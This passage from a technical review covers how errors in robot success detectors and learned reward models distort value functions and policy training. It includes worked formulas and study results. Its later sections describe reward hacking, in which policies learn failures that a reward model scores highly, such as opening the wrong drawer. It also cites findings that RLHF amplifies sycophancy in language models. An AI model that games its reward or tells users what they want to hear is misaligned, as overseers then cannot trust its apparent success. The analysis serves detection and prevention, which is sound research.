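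The threshold may also have affected the comparison between RECAP and Learning While Deploying. Wang and colleagues used one threshold for all eight tasks in their RECAP baseline, whereas the original method sets one for each task. A shared threshold can produce too many positive labels on one task and too few on another.

### Why the safeguards don't correct a wrong outcome label

These safeguards bring the values closer to what the labels imply, so if the labels favor a failing action, the values will favor it too, as the cup example shows.

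| Source of error | Safeguard | Effect on the cup example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | More episodes, or the lower of two critics | The estimates for A settle at the wrong value, and both critics learn it |
| Memorized episodes | Cross-fitting | The other episodes contain the same labeling error |
| Averages over older policies and people | Recent episodes, or targets based on better actions | Recent failures get the same wrong labels, and A counts as a better action |
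| Optimistic targets | A lower quantile where scores are spread out | The target may fall to 0.7, but A still scores higher than B |
| Small errors near a threshold | Smoothing, or leaving close cases unlabeled | A's lead of 100 steps comes from the labels, so it remains |

Correcting the error requires information from outside the labels. Liu and colleagues use expert demonstrations, from which their models learn to estimate progress without outcome labels. False acceptances can't affect those models, but the models may still wrongly rate a cup's movement toward the edge of a shelf as progress.

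In *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026), a person marks the stage at which a failed episode went wrong. Software then calculates a value for each frame, and these values rise while the attempt is going well and fall after the mistake. This labeling is much more precise than "failure", but it helps only if someone has recognized that the episode failed.

The 96-robot system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses no value function, so it avoids errors in learned values but not errors in the outcome labels.

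### Measuring progress toward a picture of success

Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *PF-RL*, calculate values from the distance between the current situation and the goal. Their model turns the current images and the images of the goal into two points, *z*ₜ and *z*(goal). The value is

*V* = −‖*z*ₜ − *z*(goal)‖.

Training makes this distance match the number of action segments left before the goal. The advantage of a segment is −1 plus the change in value. If the distance falls from 12 to 10 during one segment, the value rises by 2, so the advantage is −1 + 2 = 1.

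In a real-world test, the value rose as the robot put blocks in a bucket, dropped sharply when a block slipped from the gripper, and rose again after the robot recovered. On four difficult simulated tasks, the final policy succeeded 92 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for ordinary GRPO. The improvement on real robots is less certain. PF-RL succeeded 95 percent of the time at both folding clothes and stacking plates, compared with 90 percent for another reinforcement learning method, a difference of one trial in 20 on each task. When training on real robots, PF-RL gives each action a weight that grows with its advantage, so a small error in the advantage changes the weight slightly instead of reversing a label.

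PF-RL still needs correct outcome labels. It uses the final images of a successful episode as that episode's goal. For a failed episode during online training, the software uses a running average of the final points from successful episodes of the same task. If the detector accepts a cup on the edge of the shelf, that position becomes the episode's goal, so the movements leading to it look like progress. The mistake also shifts the average used to judge failures. Training also pulls the final points of successful episodes together and pushes failures away from them, so false acceptances would teach the model to treat edge placements like real successes.

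### Checking the learned values

A plausible value curve for a successful episode is weak evidence that the value model is accurate, as Robometer's comparisons showed. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) notes that existing measures mostly use near-perfect recordings, and adds a test of whether the model prefers the better of two actions. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for value models, found that models that track forward progress accurately can still be poor at detecting when the robot undoes its work. Models also had trouble locating failures within an episode, even when they could tell successful episodes from failed ones.

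A better test is to have a person mark the mistakes and then check whether the value drops at those moments. *ViVa* (2026) did this with 50 held-out episodes from each of three tasks. It compared RECAP's value function with one built on a video generation model and found that a higher overall correlation did not necessarily mean better values.

Such a test needs a reference that is independent of the training labels. *AWLS* (2026) tested whether a critic trained only on task success could separate clean demonstrations from noisy ones. A randomly chosen clean action had a higher advantage than a noisy one 85 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the task. The paper also found that advantages correlated with the episodes' returns, but warns that this check is partly circular because the returns come from the same success test as the training reward. In the cup example, the values would agree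 perfectly with the detector's labels and still favor the action that always fails.

Recorded episodes also can't show what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. *Mulligan* (2026) estimated the success of 16 policies from recordings and compared the estimates with tests on the robot. The rank correlation was 0.54, so the estimates were useful for choosing which policies to test but could not replace the tests. In a nut-threading task, two offline measures disagreed about one of the candidate critics. The team then tested three candidates on the robot, and each succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts.

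For a fleet, the most direct check is to group human-labeled episodes by behavior and compare each group's average value with its true success rate. The value function should not have been trained on these episodes. In the cup example, this check would show that the behavior with the higher value never succeeds.

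## How much label error training tolerates

A success detector can mislabel many episodes and still show which behavior works better, as long as its error rates are the same for every behavior. If the errors favor the worse behavior, far fewer of them can make it look like the better one.

### When errors don't depend on the behavior

Suppose a detector accepts a share *a* of all failures and rejects a share *b* of all successes, whatever the robot did. A behavior that succeeds with probability *p* then gets the label "success" with probability

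*q* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

The first *a* is the same for every behavior, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

*q*₁ − *q*₂ = (1 − *a* − *b*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂).

The labels shrink the true gap by a constant factor. While *a* + *b* is below 1, the better behavior still gets more success labels. At 1 the labels carry no information, and above 1 the worse behavior gets more success labels. The factor equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a published score gives a rough idea of the shrinkage.

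Detecting a smaller gap takes more episodes, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − *a* − *b*)². The table shows how many episodes of each behavior are needed to distinguish an 80 percent success rate from a 70 percent one, with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

| Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Balanced accuracy | Gap shrinks to | Episodes per behavior |
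|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 10 points | 290 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 8 points | 510 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.80 | 6 points | 990 |
| 31% | 15% | 0.77 | 5.4 points | 1,090 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.60 | 2 points | 9,700 |

The best average score in FailBench was 0.77, and the best score on contact-rich assembly without cropping was 0.60. If those errors were random, training on the detectors' labels would take about 4 and 33 times as much data, respectively, as training on perfect labels. The 96-robot fleet could record 9,700 attempts within a day, but training a policy involves comparing many pairs of behaviors, and some situations are rare.

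### When errors favor one behavior

Suppose behavior A succeeds 70 percent of the time and behavior B 80 percent. One detector mislabels 30 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures for both behaviors. Another mislabels only 10 percent of each behavior's successes and 10 percent of B's failures, but 40 percent of A's failures.

| | Random errors | Errors that favor A |
|---|---|---|
| A's episodes labeled "success" | 58% | 75% |
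| B's episodes labeled "success" | 62% | 74% |
| Wrong labels, if A and B are equally common | 30% | 14.5% |
| Behavior that looks better | B | A |

The detector with half as many wrong labels gets the order wrong, and collecting more episodes only makes that wrong order look more certain. The order reverses when the detector labels more than 37 percent of A's failures as successes.

An even smaller difference in false rejections would reverse the ranking of A and B. If the detector accepted 10 percent of failures after either behavior and rejected 10 percent of A's successes, the ranking would reverse once it rejected more than 20 percent of B's. Successes outnumber failures here, so each percentage point of false rejection changes more labels than a point of false acceptance. Late in training, when the remaining behaviors differ by only a point or two, a difference of a few points in the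 false rejection rate is enough to reverse their ranking.

This is how the detector in the cup example reversed the advantages, and the damage can grow as the policy optimizes the labels.

### Filtered imitation

In filtered imitation, false acceptances do more harm per episode than false rejections. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. If the detector rejects a fifth of the successes at random and makes no other mistakes, the training set is smaller but contains only successes. If it instead accepts a fifth of the failures, one in six training episodes is a failure.

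Random errors also slow improvement from round to round. If A and B start out equally common and the policy reproduces behaviors as often as they appear in its training set, one round of filtering with correct labels raises B's share from 50 to 53.3 percent. If the labeler rejects 30 percent of successes and accepts 30 percent of failures, B's share rises to only 51.7 percent, so the same improvement takes about twice as many rounds. If it rejects 30 percent of successes but accepts no failures, B's share still rises to 53.3 percent, because A and B lose the same fraction of their successes.

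Systematic false rejections can remove one way of doing the task from the training set. If a detector rejects successes whenever the arm blocks the camera, the training set loses the motions that block it, which may be the only ones that work in a cluttered scene.

Correct labels don't guarantee improvement either. In *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot practiced ten pick-and-place tasks and learned to copy its own successes, which the simulator identified without error. Its average success rate fell from 59.3 to 45.5 percent over six rounds. When the team kept an update only if the new policy did at least as well as the previous one on 200 new test episodes, the rate fell only from 60.2 to 58.0 percent. A fleet operator whose policy gets worse after training on its own successes therefore can't assume the labels were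 at fault.

### Weighted imitation

Weighted imitation copies every episode but gives more weight to those with better labels or scores. If a rejected episode keeps a fifth of the weight of an accepted one, a false rejection removes four fifths of a good example's weight instead of all of it, but the policy also copies every correctly rejected failure at that reduced weight. The gap between the average weights of two behaviors still shrinks by the factor 1 − *a* − *b*, and it still reverses if the labels accept the worse behavior more often.

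Many methods make an episode's weight grow exponentially with its score. Scoring an episode two units too high then multiplies its weight by *e*², or about 7.4, so one badly overrated failure can outweigh several good episodes.

Weights can also come from the recordings themselves. An older method called BCND (behavioral cloning from noisy demonstrations) assumes that most of the data is good and gives more weight to actions that agree with the predictions of earlier versions of the policy. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) tested it on simulated tasks after adding noise to some of the recorded states and actions. BCND trains five policies together, so the fair comparison is with five policies trained without weights. BCND scored 52.9 percent on picking up an object, compared with 51.4 percent for the unweighted policies,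 and 71.0 percent on pushing one, compared with 72.3 percent. Its results varied a lot between runs, which the paper attributes to noisy examples distorting the weights early in training.

### Conditioning on the outcome or advantage

As in RECAP, a false acceptance gives a bad action the label that the policy receives in deployment. A false rejection gives a good action the other label, so the policy still learns the action but is less likely to use it.

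In *PAVE*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of random label errors directly. Their value function scores stretches of 20 actions from a simulated robot's own attempts, and the top 30 percent for each task get a positive label. They flipped some of these labels at random, retrained the policy, and repeated this with five random seeds. LIBERO-Plus tests a policy under changes such as new camera angles and lighting, and the RoboTwin test uses tasks for two-armed robots in randomized scenes.

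| Labels on the robot's own attempts | Success on LIBERO-Plus | Success on RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| 10% flipped | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| 20% flipped | 82.7% | 41.1% |
| Shuffled within each task | 81.7% | 39.6% |
| No labels | 81.6% | 39.8% |

Shuffled labels were no worse than no labels, so purely random errors seem to remove the benefit of labeling without doing further harm. Training on the unchanged labels scored 5.3 points higher than training on shuffled ones on LIBERO-Plus, and 5.6 points higher on RoboTwin. Flipping just 10 percent of the labels removed 60 percent of that benefit on LIBERO-Plus and half of it on RoboTwin. Flipping 20 percent removed about 80 and 73 percent. The factor 1 − *a* − *b* falls by only 20 percent when 10 percent of labels are flipped and by 40 percent when 20 percent are, so the policy lost more than the formula alone would predict.

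One reason is that positive labels are the minority. If positive and negative labels are flipped at the same rate, flipping 10 percent turns 3 of every 30 positive labels negative and 7 of every 70 negative labels positive. About a fifth of the resulting positive labels are wrong. With 20 percent flipped, more than a third are wrong.

The training recipe is also sensitive to other small changes. Labeling the top 40 percent positive instead of the top 30 percent lowered the LIBERO-Plus score by 2.5 points, even with no labels flipped. Some of the loss from flipping could therefore come from departing from carefully tuned settings.

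Each flipped label covered a short stretch of action, not a whole episode. A wrong outcome label distorts the value function's targets throughout an episode, so 10 percent wrong outcomes might do more damage than 10 percent flipped stretches. But the policy also trained on expert demonstrations, which kept their positive labels and appeared three times as often as the robot's own attempts. A fleet with few demonstrations would have less protection from label errors. Zhao and colleagues also warn that flipping labels at random doesn't test the effect of systematic errors, such as mislabeling rare recoveries.

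#### Failures marked as failures

A policy may not learn from a failure even if it is labeled correctly. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks with hidden traps, such as a lock whose key turns counterclockwise. They trained two VLAs either on successes alone or on successes and failures, with "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" added to the instruction. In the tests, the policies always received the success text and had up to three attempts at each of 31 new versions of the tasks.

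| Policy | Solved after training on successes | Solved after adding marked failures |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 training steps | 5 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| π0.5, 50,000 training steps | 7 of 31 | 2 of 31 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 of 31 | 1 of 31 |

The simulator supplied correct outcomes, so label errors didn't cause the drop. Because total training was fixed, the policies with failures in their data were trained on fewer successes, but Xie and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. The coarseness of outcome labels may also matter, since they mark a whole attempt as failed, while PAVE can give its good beginning a positive label. If a fleet's policy doesn't benefit from marked failures, the operator can leave them out.

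### Offline reinforcement learning

If the outcome is the only reward, random errors shrink the differences in value between behaviors but keep their order. Most robot systems also reward speed, and that can change the order even when the errors are random. In RECAP's reward, a behavior that takes *T* steps has an average return of −*T* − *C*(1 − *q*), where *C* is the failure penalty. The difference between two behaviors is therefore

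*C*(1 − *a* − *b*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂) − (*T*₁ − *T*₂).

With *C* = 1,000 and correct labels, succeeding 30 percentage points more often justifies up to 300 extra steps. If the detector mislabels a fifth of successes and a fifth of failures (*a* = *b* = 0.2), the same improvement justifies only 180. A careful placement that takes 200 steps longer than a hasty one then scores worse, so the policy learns to rush. Dividing *C* by 1 − *a* − *b* would restore the 300-step limit. The discount in Learning While Deploying also favors faster behavior, so random errors could have a similar effect there.

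With GRPO, false rejections can also disturb the training of a policy that is already good. Suppose a policy succeeds 95 percent of the time and the detector rejects 10 percent of successes. In groups of eight attempts, every attempt succeeds 66 percent of the time, and correct labels would produce no update. But the detector rejects at least one attempt in 57 percent of those groups, so about 38 percent of all groups would produce an update based only on label errors. If the errors are random, these updates cancel out on average, but they make training less stable.

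Wang and colleagues tested GRPO with uninformative labels by shuffling the success labels among a simulated robot's eight attempts from each starting position. After six rounds, the policy trained on true labels was only 1.2 points better on average than the one trained on shuffled labels (95 percent confidence interval −0.4 to 2.9). The team had decided beforehand to count a difference of 3 points as evidence that the labels mattered.

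This doesn't show that GRPO can learn from meaningless labels. Six rounds with true labels improved the policy by only about 1.7 points, so there was little benefit to lose. The errors also affected only the training labels. After each round, the software used true outcomes to decide whether to keep the new policy, so it could reject harmful updates. A fleet that uses the same faulty detector for training and testing lacks that protection.

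### Errors in one direction

Studies of bad demonstrations show the difference between random and systematic errors more clearly. They corrupt the recorded actions or behavior, not the outcome labels, so their percentages don't apply directly to a success detector. They are still relevant because a false acceptance in filtered imitation also gives the policy a bad example to copy.

Chen and colleagues added noise to each recorded state and each recorded action with a probability of 20 percent. They then used plain imitation learning to train a policy to pick up an object in simulation.

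| Noise | Success |
|---|---|
| Bell curve centered on zero | 44.4% |
| Bell curve shifted by 0.4 | 8.8% |
| Two bell curves, at 0.4 and −0.4 | 45.4% |
| Uniform, centered on zero | 74.8% |
| Uniform, shifted by 0.4 | 0.0% |
| Half bell curve, half uniform, both centered on zero | 17.8% |

The shifted noise is also larger than the noise centered on zero, so comparing those rows alone doesn't show that direction matters. The two-peaked noise is a better comparison because its errors are about as large as those of the shifted bell curve but go in both directions. The policy succeeded 45.4 percent of the time with the two-peaked noise and 8.8 percent with the shifted bell curve.

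Imitation that minimizes squared error learns the average recorded action. If a fifth of the actions are off by 0.4 in the same direction, the average is off by 0.08, and more recordings only bring the policy closer to that wrong average. Errors in opposite directions cancel out. This explanation doesn't fit the last row, where the noise also averages zero, so something besides the direction of the errors must matter.

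Real demonstrations can also share the same error. In Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, 30 of 130 demonstrations showed a robot arm releasing a cup at a displaced point, where the cup toppled. A small policy trained on all 130 succeeded in 5 of 20 trials, and in 20 of 20 after retraining without those 30. The VLA π0.5 succeeded in 2 of 20 trials with the bad demonstrations and 19 of 20 without them.

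The bad demonstrations made up 23 percent of the total and led to failure in 75 and 90 percent of trials. In 17 of the VLA's 18 failures, the arm swayed and knocked the object over, a mistake it had learned from the bad demonstrations. A detector that labeled one kind of failed placement as successes would supply similarly consistent bad examples.

### Remedies and what they assume

Label smoothing trains a model toward softer targets, such as 0.9 for a success and 0.1 for a failure. This keeps a few wrong labels from making a value function too confident. Smoothing assumes that errors are about equally likely everywhere. With targets of 1 − *ε* and *ε*, the average target for a behavior is *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*q*, where *q* is the fraction of its labels that are successes. The behavior with the larger share of success labels therefore still has the higher value, so smoothing can't correct the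 order if label errors have given the worse behavior that larger share.

Loss correction uses the known error rates to undo the shrinkage. In its simplest form, it replaces each label *ŷ*, which is 1 or 0, with

(*ŷ* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

The average of the corrected labels is the true success rate. For a detector that accepts 31 percent of failures and rejects 15 percent of successes, an accepted episode counts as 1.28 and a rejected one as −0.57. If both error rates are 40 percent, the values are 3 and −2, so individual labels become very noisy. Reinforcement learning can use these numbers as rewards. In imitation learning, a negative weight pushes the policy away from an action, which can make training unstable.

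The correction assumes that the operator knows *a* and *b* and that they are the same for every behavior. In the earlier example, the detector accepts 28 percent of failures and rejects 10 percent of successes over A and B together. Correcting with those rates gives success rates of 76 percent for A and 74 percent for B, which still wrongly ranks A above B. Using separate rates for A and B gives the true success rates of 70 and 80 percent. But the operator must know that A and B need separate rates, and must have enough human-labeled failures of each to estimate them.

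Discarding uncertain episodes works if the detector is less confident when it is wrong, as the VLM was with object names in Sumers and colleagues' experiment. It doesn't help with confident errors, and it can remove too many episodes from difficult situations, such as those with a blocked view.

A filter that selects data by how typical it looks relies on most of the data being good. Chen and colleagues used one to choose trusted data, then trained a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step, to repair much of the rest. With the original Gaussian noise, the success rate was 90.5 percent when they trusted the most typical half of the data. It was 53.8 percent when they trusted 90 percent of the data, because too much noise got through, and 3.0 percent when they trusted only 30 percent, because too little data remained.

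The method also raised success from 8.8 to 76.4 percent with the shifted bell-curve noise, so systematic errors can be repaired when they are a recognizable minority. The method didn't help with uniform noise centered on zero, which doesn't stand out from the other data. Like Holk and colleagues' filter, it would fail if most of the data contained the same mistake.

If an operator finds the bad episodes after training, more training on clean data may not be enough. In Li and colleagues' tests, it raised the VLA's successes from 2 to 18 of 20 trials, but the small policy's only from 5 to 9. Retraining without the bad demonstrations worked for both.

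### Why no single percentage is safe

The effect of label errors depends on what the wrongly labeled episodes contain, so an error rate that one fleet tolerates could harm another. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata, 2026) trained a policy to lift a cube in simulation, using 50 successful demonstrations. Adding 50 failed ones without marking them as failures changed the success rate from 71.0 to 71.6 percent, averaged over five training runs. Bad data made no measurable difference there even at half of the training set, whereas 23 percent did severe damage in the case of the robot with the cup.

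The likely explanation is that operators fail at lifting a cube in many different ways, and much of each failed attempt is still good movement. The bad cup demonstrations, by contrast, all taught the same wrong release. The choice of failures may matter even within one task. When Miyamoto and colleagues added only ten failures, the average success rate ranged from 70.4 to 76.0 percent depending on how closely they resembled successes, although results also varied by several percentage points between training runs.

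How much information a given share of wrong labels destroys also depends on the success rate. If 95 percent of attempts succeed, a detector that labels every attempt a success is wrong only 5 percent of the time, but its labels carry no information about which attempts succeeded. If half of attempts succeed, the same 5 percent error rate usually leaves most of that information intact.

A fleet operator can measure the tolerance by having people label one round of episodes, then training three versions of the policy from the same starting point. One uses the human labels, one uses the detector's labels, and one uses the human labels with random errors added at the detector's false acceptance and false rejection rates. If the policy trained with random errors does nearly as well as the one trained on human labels, but the one trained on the detector's labels does much worse, the problem is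 which episodes the detector gets wrong, and collecting more data won't solve it. If the random errors and the detector's labels hurt the policy about equally, more episodes or a loss correction may be enough. People should judge the test episodes. Each version needs several training runs because differences of two or three points can arise by chance.

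## Testing whether a policy will exploit its success detector

Training three versions of a policy shows how much a detector's errors matter, but only after the training is done. An operator can predict some of the damage beforehand from the starting policy's own episodes. Exploitation is the main problem to predict. It occurs when training makes a policy more likely to produce failures that its detector scores highly.

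### How training finds a detector's errors

Exploitation doesn't require any intent. Training makes high-scoring behaviors more common, and some failures score highly.

Filtered imitation is the simplest example. Suppose a robot trying to place a cup on a shelf succeeds in 30 percent of episodes, leaves the cup on the edge in 10 percent, and fails more obviously in the other 60 percent. Its detector accepts 36 percent of all episodes. If the next policy reproduces each behavior as often as it appears among the accepted episodes, that behavior's new share is its old share times its acceptance rate, divided by 0.36.

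| Outcome | Share before | Accepted | Share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 30% | 90% | 75% |
| Cup on the edge | 10% | 60% | 17% |
| Obvious failure | 60% | 5% | 8% |

The detector accepts successes more often than edge placements, but edge placements still increase because they replace obvious failures. If the policy had started with 80 percent successes and 10 percent of each kind of failure, the same detector would have accepted 78.5 percent of episodes, and edge placements would have fallen from 10 to 7.6 percent. A detector may therefore be safe for a policy that starts with a high success rate even if a weaker policy would exploit it.

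Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a policy trained on a nut-assembly task using only a VLM's rewards. The VLM often gave rewards before the task was complete. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

A milder case occurred on a real robot when Liang and colleagues used RoboReward both to reward a pretrained policy and to determine when each episode was over. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, so the software ended the episode early and training reinforced the mistake. The success rate rose from 20 to 55 percent with RoboReward, but reached 85 percent when Robometer was used for both purposes. In a second task, the reward model also determined when the robot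 should move on to the next stage. The success rate stayed at 20 percent with RoboReward and rose to 70 percent with Robometer.

### A policy that learned to open the wrong drawer

Robometer had a similar weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An episode was a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimeters open. It was a "wrong-object failure" if the middle drawer did not and the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimeters further out. The simulator measured both outcomes, so the reward model's mistakes could not affect how episodes were classified.

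The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 percent of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. Each training run then used 5,040 episodes and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. In the main experiment, the reward was Robometer's success probability at the end of the episode. The control runs instead used the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

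| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The increase of 1.6 points is too small to distinguish from zero. Over eight runs with each reward, the policies trained on Robometer ended with 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than those trained on true completion (95 percent confidence interval 5.0 to 11.6). All the runs started from the same policy and used the same training method, so this difference must come from the reward.

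The published recipe rewards progress at every step and ends the episode once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer episodes, 89 percent of wrong-object failures passed that test, compared with 73 percent of successes.

The table also leaves out episodes in which the robot opened both drawers, because those count as successes. The share of all episodes in which the robot pulled out the upper drawer rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and by 5.0 points with true completion.

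Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting policy and drawer layout, and compared episodes from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over five runs, 189 failures of other kinds became wrong-object failures and 302 became successes, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. The policy had mostly learned to open a drawer where it had previously accomplished little, and it often opened the wrong one.

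The effect carried over to a real robot. The team ran the first set of policies on a Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 percent with the starting policy to 24.2 percent after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0 percent after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent after training on Robometer and 20.0 percent after training on true completion. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-object failures has a confidence interval of 4.2 to 25.0 points, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the difference uncertain.

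### Why the usual checks missed the problem

A team tracking only the success rate would have seen it rise by 10 points and concluded that training was working. Testing Robometer beforehand would also have been reassuring, because its ROC-AUC for separating successes from failures was 0.850 on 512 episodes from the starting policy.

For separating successes from wrong-object failures, however, the ROC-AUC was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure hides this because it is an average over both kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, most of which made little progress and were easy to recognize:

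0.850 = (72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914.

A policy with more easy failures would make the same reward model look even better.

In the runs with the other starting policy, Robometer tended to score wrong-object failures above successes. Its ROC-AUC for separating successes from these failures was 0.372, compared with 0.813 overall. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring episodes were wrong-object failures.

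To find out why, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos with different instructions. Successful episodes averaged 0.68 with the correct instruction and 0.01 with "pick up the cup", so the score does depend on the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", episodes where the robot had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those where it had opened only the top drawer averaged 0.60. The score depended on whether a drawer had opened, and hardly at all on whether it was the right one. RoboReward-8B had the same problem.

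### Which outcomes become more common

Reinforcement learning methods usually limit how far a policy can move from its starting point. A common way to write this is to maximize

average reward − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀),

where *π* is the new policy and *π*₀ the starting policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' episodes differ. A large *β* keeps the new policy close to the old one, so optimization is weak.

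Suppose the new policy could give any probability to each possible episode *τ*. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one episode to another brings no gain. This means that *r*(*τ*) − *β* log(*π*(*τ*)/*π*₀(*τ*)), where *r*(*τ*) is the episode's reward, must be the same for every episode. Solving for *π* gives

*π*(*τ*) ∝ *π*₀(*τ*) exp(*r*(*τ*)/*β*).

Each episode's probability is thus its old probability times exp(reward/*β*), rescaled so that the total is 1. The new share of an outcome *c*, such as opening the wrong drawer, is

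*p*(*c*) = *p*₀(*c*) × (average of exp(*r*/*β*) over episodes with outcome *c*) / (average of exp(*r*/*β*) over all episodes).

When *β* is large, exp(*r*/*β*) is approximately 1 + *r*/*β*, and the formula becomes

*p*(*c*) ≈ *p*₀(*c*) × [1 + (mean reward of *c* − mean reward of all episodes)/*β*].

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common when its mean reward is above the overall mean. A type of failure can therefore become more common even if successes score higher.

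In the drawer experiment, Robometer's mean score was 0.61 for wrong-object failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all episodes, so the mean for the other failures must have been about 0.18. Wrong-object failures scored 0.29 above the overall mean and successes 0.32, so the two should grow at nearly the same relative rate. The middle rows of this table apply the full formula as if every episode had its group's mean score.

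| | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| *β* = 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| *β* = 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| *β* = 0.25 | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Measured after training on Robometer | 27% | 25% | 48% |

The measured result is close to the row for *β* = 0.5, but with more wrong-object failures and fewer successes. Luo and colleagues used the scores of all 512 episodes to make a more exact prediction, that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The average increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula probably underestimated wrong-object failures because it only changes how often existing behavior occurs, while training also creates new behavior.

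Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) had already derived the same condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs. They also show that the change in a behavior's share is proportional to *p*₀(1 − *p*₀), so a failure that the starting policy almost never makes can grow only slowly at first.

Mean scores become a less reliable guide to which failures will grow as optimization gets stronger, because exp(*r*/*β*) then gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring episodes. A type of failure with a low mean score can still become more common if a few of its episodes score extremely high. Luo and colleagues saw the effect of strong optimization in smaller experiments, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that determined the policy's movements. In one run, training settled on the highest-scoring patterns.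 Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 episodes, and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that would have revealed the problem.

#### Choosing the right comparison

Comparing a failure's score with the mean over all episodes is appropriate only if the failure can replace any other outcome. In Luo and colleagues' second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a cube of another color stood nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack took the place of a correct one. The team therefore compared the scores of those two outcomes.

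Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions. When a near-red cube stood in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct stacks 0.55, and training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent. When the cubes changed places, wrong stacks scored 0.52 on average and correct stacks 0.73, and training reduced the share of wrong stacks from 18 percent to zero.

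The mean over all episodes was 0.34 in the second arrangement. If the team had compared the wrong stacks with that mean, they would have predicted an increase. An operator therefore needs to know something about how the policy chooses between outcomes before using the rule.

### A four-step check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check with four steps.

1. Run the starting policy on a set of test episodes.
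2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score each episode with the reward model intended for training.
4. Flag the reward model if the mean score of the wrong-object failures is higher than that of the episodes they compete with.

The test was applied to nine sets of training runs. In the table, "Re-rendered Robometer" is an attempt to repair the reward. The last column shows how much more wrong-object failures increased with the learned reward than with a reward based on the true outcome.

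| Task | Reward | Predicted to increase? | Wrong-object failures | Difference from true reward (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, first policy | RoboReward-8B | Yes | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer's recipe | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, second policy | Robometer | Yes | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer, first policy | Re-rendered Robometer | No | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
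| Stacking, near-red cube in the high-scoring position | Robometer | Yes | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, cubes swapped | Robometer | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red or blue cube | Robometer | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red cube in the high-scoring position | Re-rendered Robometer | No | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

The check was right all nine times. The team made seven of the predictions before training, all except those for the two drawer experiments with the ordinary Robometer reward. The nine tests are not all independent, because four share one drawer policy and another four share one stacking policy. But four of the predictions were that wrong-object failures would not increase, so the check doesn't simply flag every reward.

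The check took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The 96-robot phone-packing fleet could record 512 attempts in about 15 minutes, so most of the work for a fleet would be labeling them by hand.

It also seems to work on real video. Luo and colleagues scored the starting policy's 120 trials on the Franka arm and found a mean score of 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all trials. Only ten of the trials were wrong-object failures, so a few examples are enough to show a gap this large.

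The check's main limitation is that someone has to name the failure beforehand. The team could test for wrong-object failures because they had already thought of them. They studied only two simulated tasks, repeated one on a real robot, and used small single-task policies instead of VLAs. Nobody has yet shown that the check works for edge placements or half-inserted plugs.

The derivation isn't specific to wrong objects, however, so an operator could repeat the fourth step for every failure type on a list. With a detector that outputs only "success" or "failure", the mean score is the acceptance rate. In the cup example, the check would flag edge placements because the detector accepts 60 percent of them but only 36 percent of all episodes. The check can't detect a failure that the starting policy never produces, because there is no score to compare.

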